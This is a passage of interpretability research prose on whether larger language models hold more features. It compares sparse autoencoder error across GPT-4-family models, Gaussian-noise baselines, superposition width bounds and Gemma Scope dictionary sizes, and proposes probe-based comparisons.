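We would expect larger models to have more features, since they store more facts and can distinguish more concepts. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's SAEs for several models in the GPT-4 family, all with 32 active latents. The SAEs for larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

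More features in total would explain this, because a dictionary of a given size would cover a smaller share of them. So would more active features per token. Regardless of dictionary size, 32 correct latents leave 36% of the squared length unexplained if 50 equally strong, orthogonal features are active, and 68% if 100 are active.

Larger models are also wider, which could produce the same result even in data with no features. For Gaussian noise in $D$ dimensions, the error scales as an estimated $n^{-2k/D}$, where $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ is the number active. With 32 active latents, the exponent is −0.083 in 768 dimensions and −0.021 in 3,072. Like the larger GPT-4 models, the wider data need more latents to reach the same error and improve more slowly as latents are added.

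OpenAI's comparison across model sizes used only $k=32$. Varying both $n$ and $k$ for every model would help separate these explanations. If larger models mainly have more features in total, the difference in error should shrink as the dictionaries grow. If they mainly have more active features, the difference should persist in very large dictionaries and shrink only as $k$ increases. Repeating the test on Gaussian data with the same covariance as each model's activations would show how much of the difference comes from width and uneven variance.

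Deng and colleagues provide a little evidence about how the number of active features changes with model size. In the token embeddings of small models, they estimated that this number increased with embedding width, but more slowly than the width. By the $\sqrt{k/d}$ estimate, interference would then be lower in the wider models. This may not hold in later layers, where a token's activations also include information from its context.

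The theory of superposition sets much looser limits on the total number of features. In the toy models of Guo and colleagues, the width needed to give every feature a direction grows as $k\log(n/k)$, where $n$ is the total number of features and $k$ is the number active at once. With 100 active features per token, increasing the total from one million to ten million would require only 25% more width. A somewhat wider model could therefore represent many more features without having many more active at once, though it may not do so.

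We can't infer a model's feature count from dictionary sizes, because researchers choose those sizes to fit the resources available. The Gemma Scope release contains more than 30 million latents, though Lieberum and colleagues say many probably overlap. The dictionaries total about 10.5 million latents for the 2B base model, 22.6 million for the 9B and 0.4 million for the 27B. The largest model has the fewest because the release covers only three of its layers, with one dictionary size. The Qwen3 transcoders used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) each have 163,840 latents, regardless of model size.

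A comparison that doesn't depend on dictionaries might work better. Researchers could take a fixed list of several thousand concepts, train a probe for each one on models of different sizes, and test which concepts each model represents and uses. This would cover only the concepts on the list, but it would show whether larger models represent more of them. Running the probes on ordinary text would also show whether more of them are active at once in larger models.
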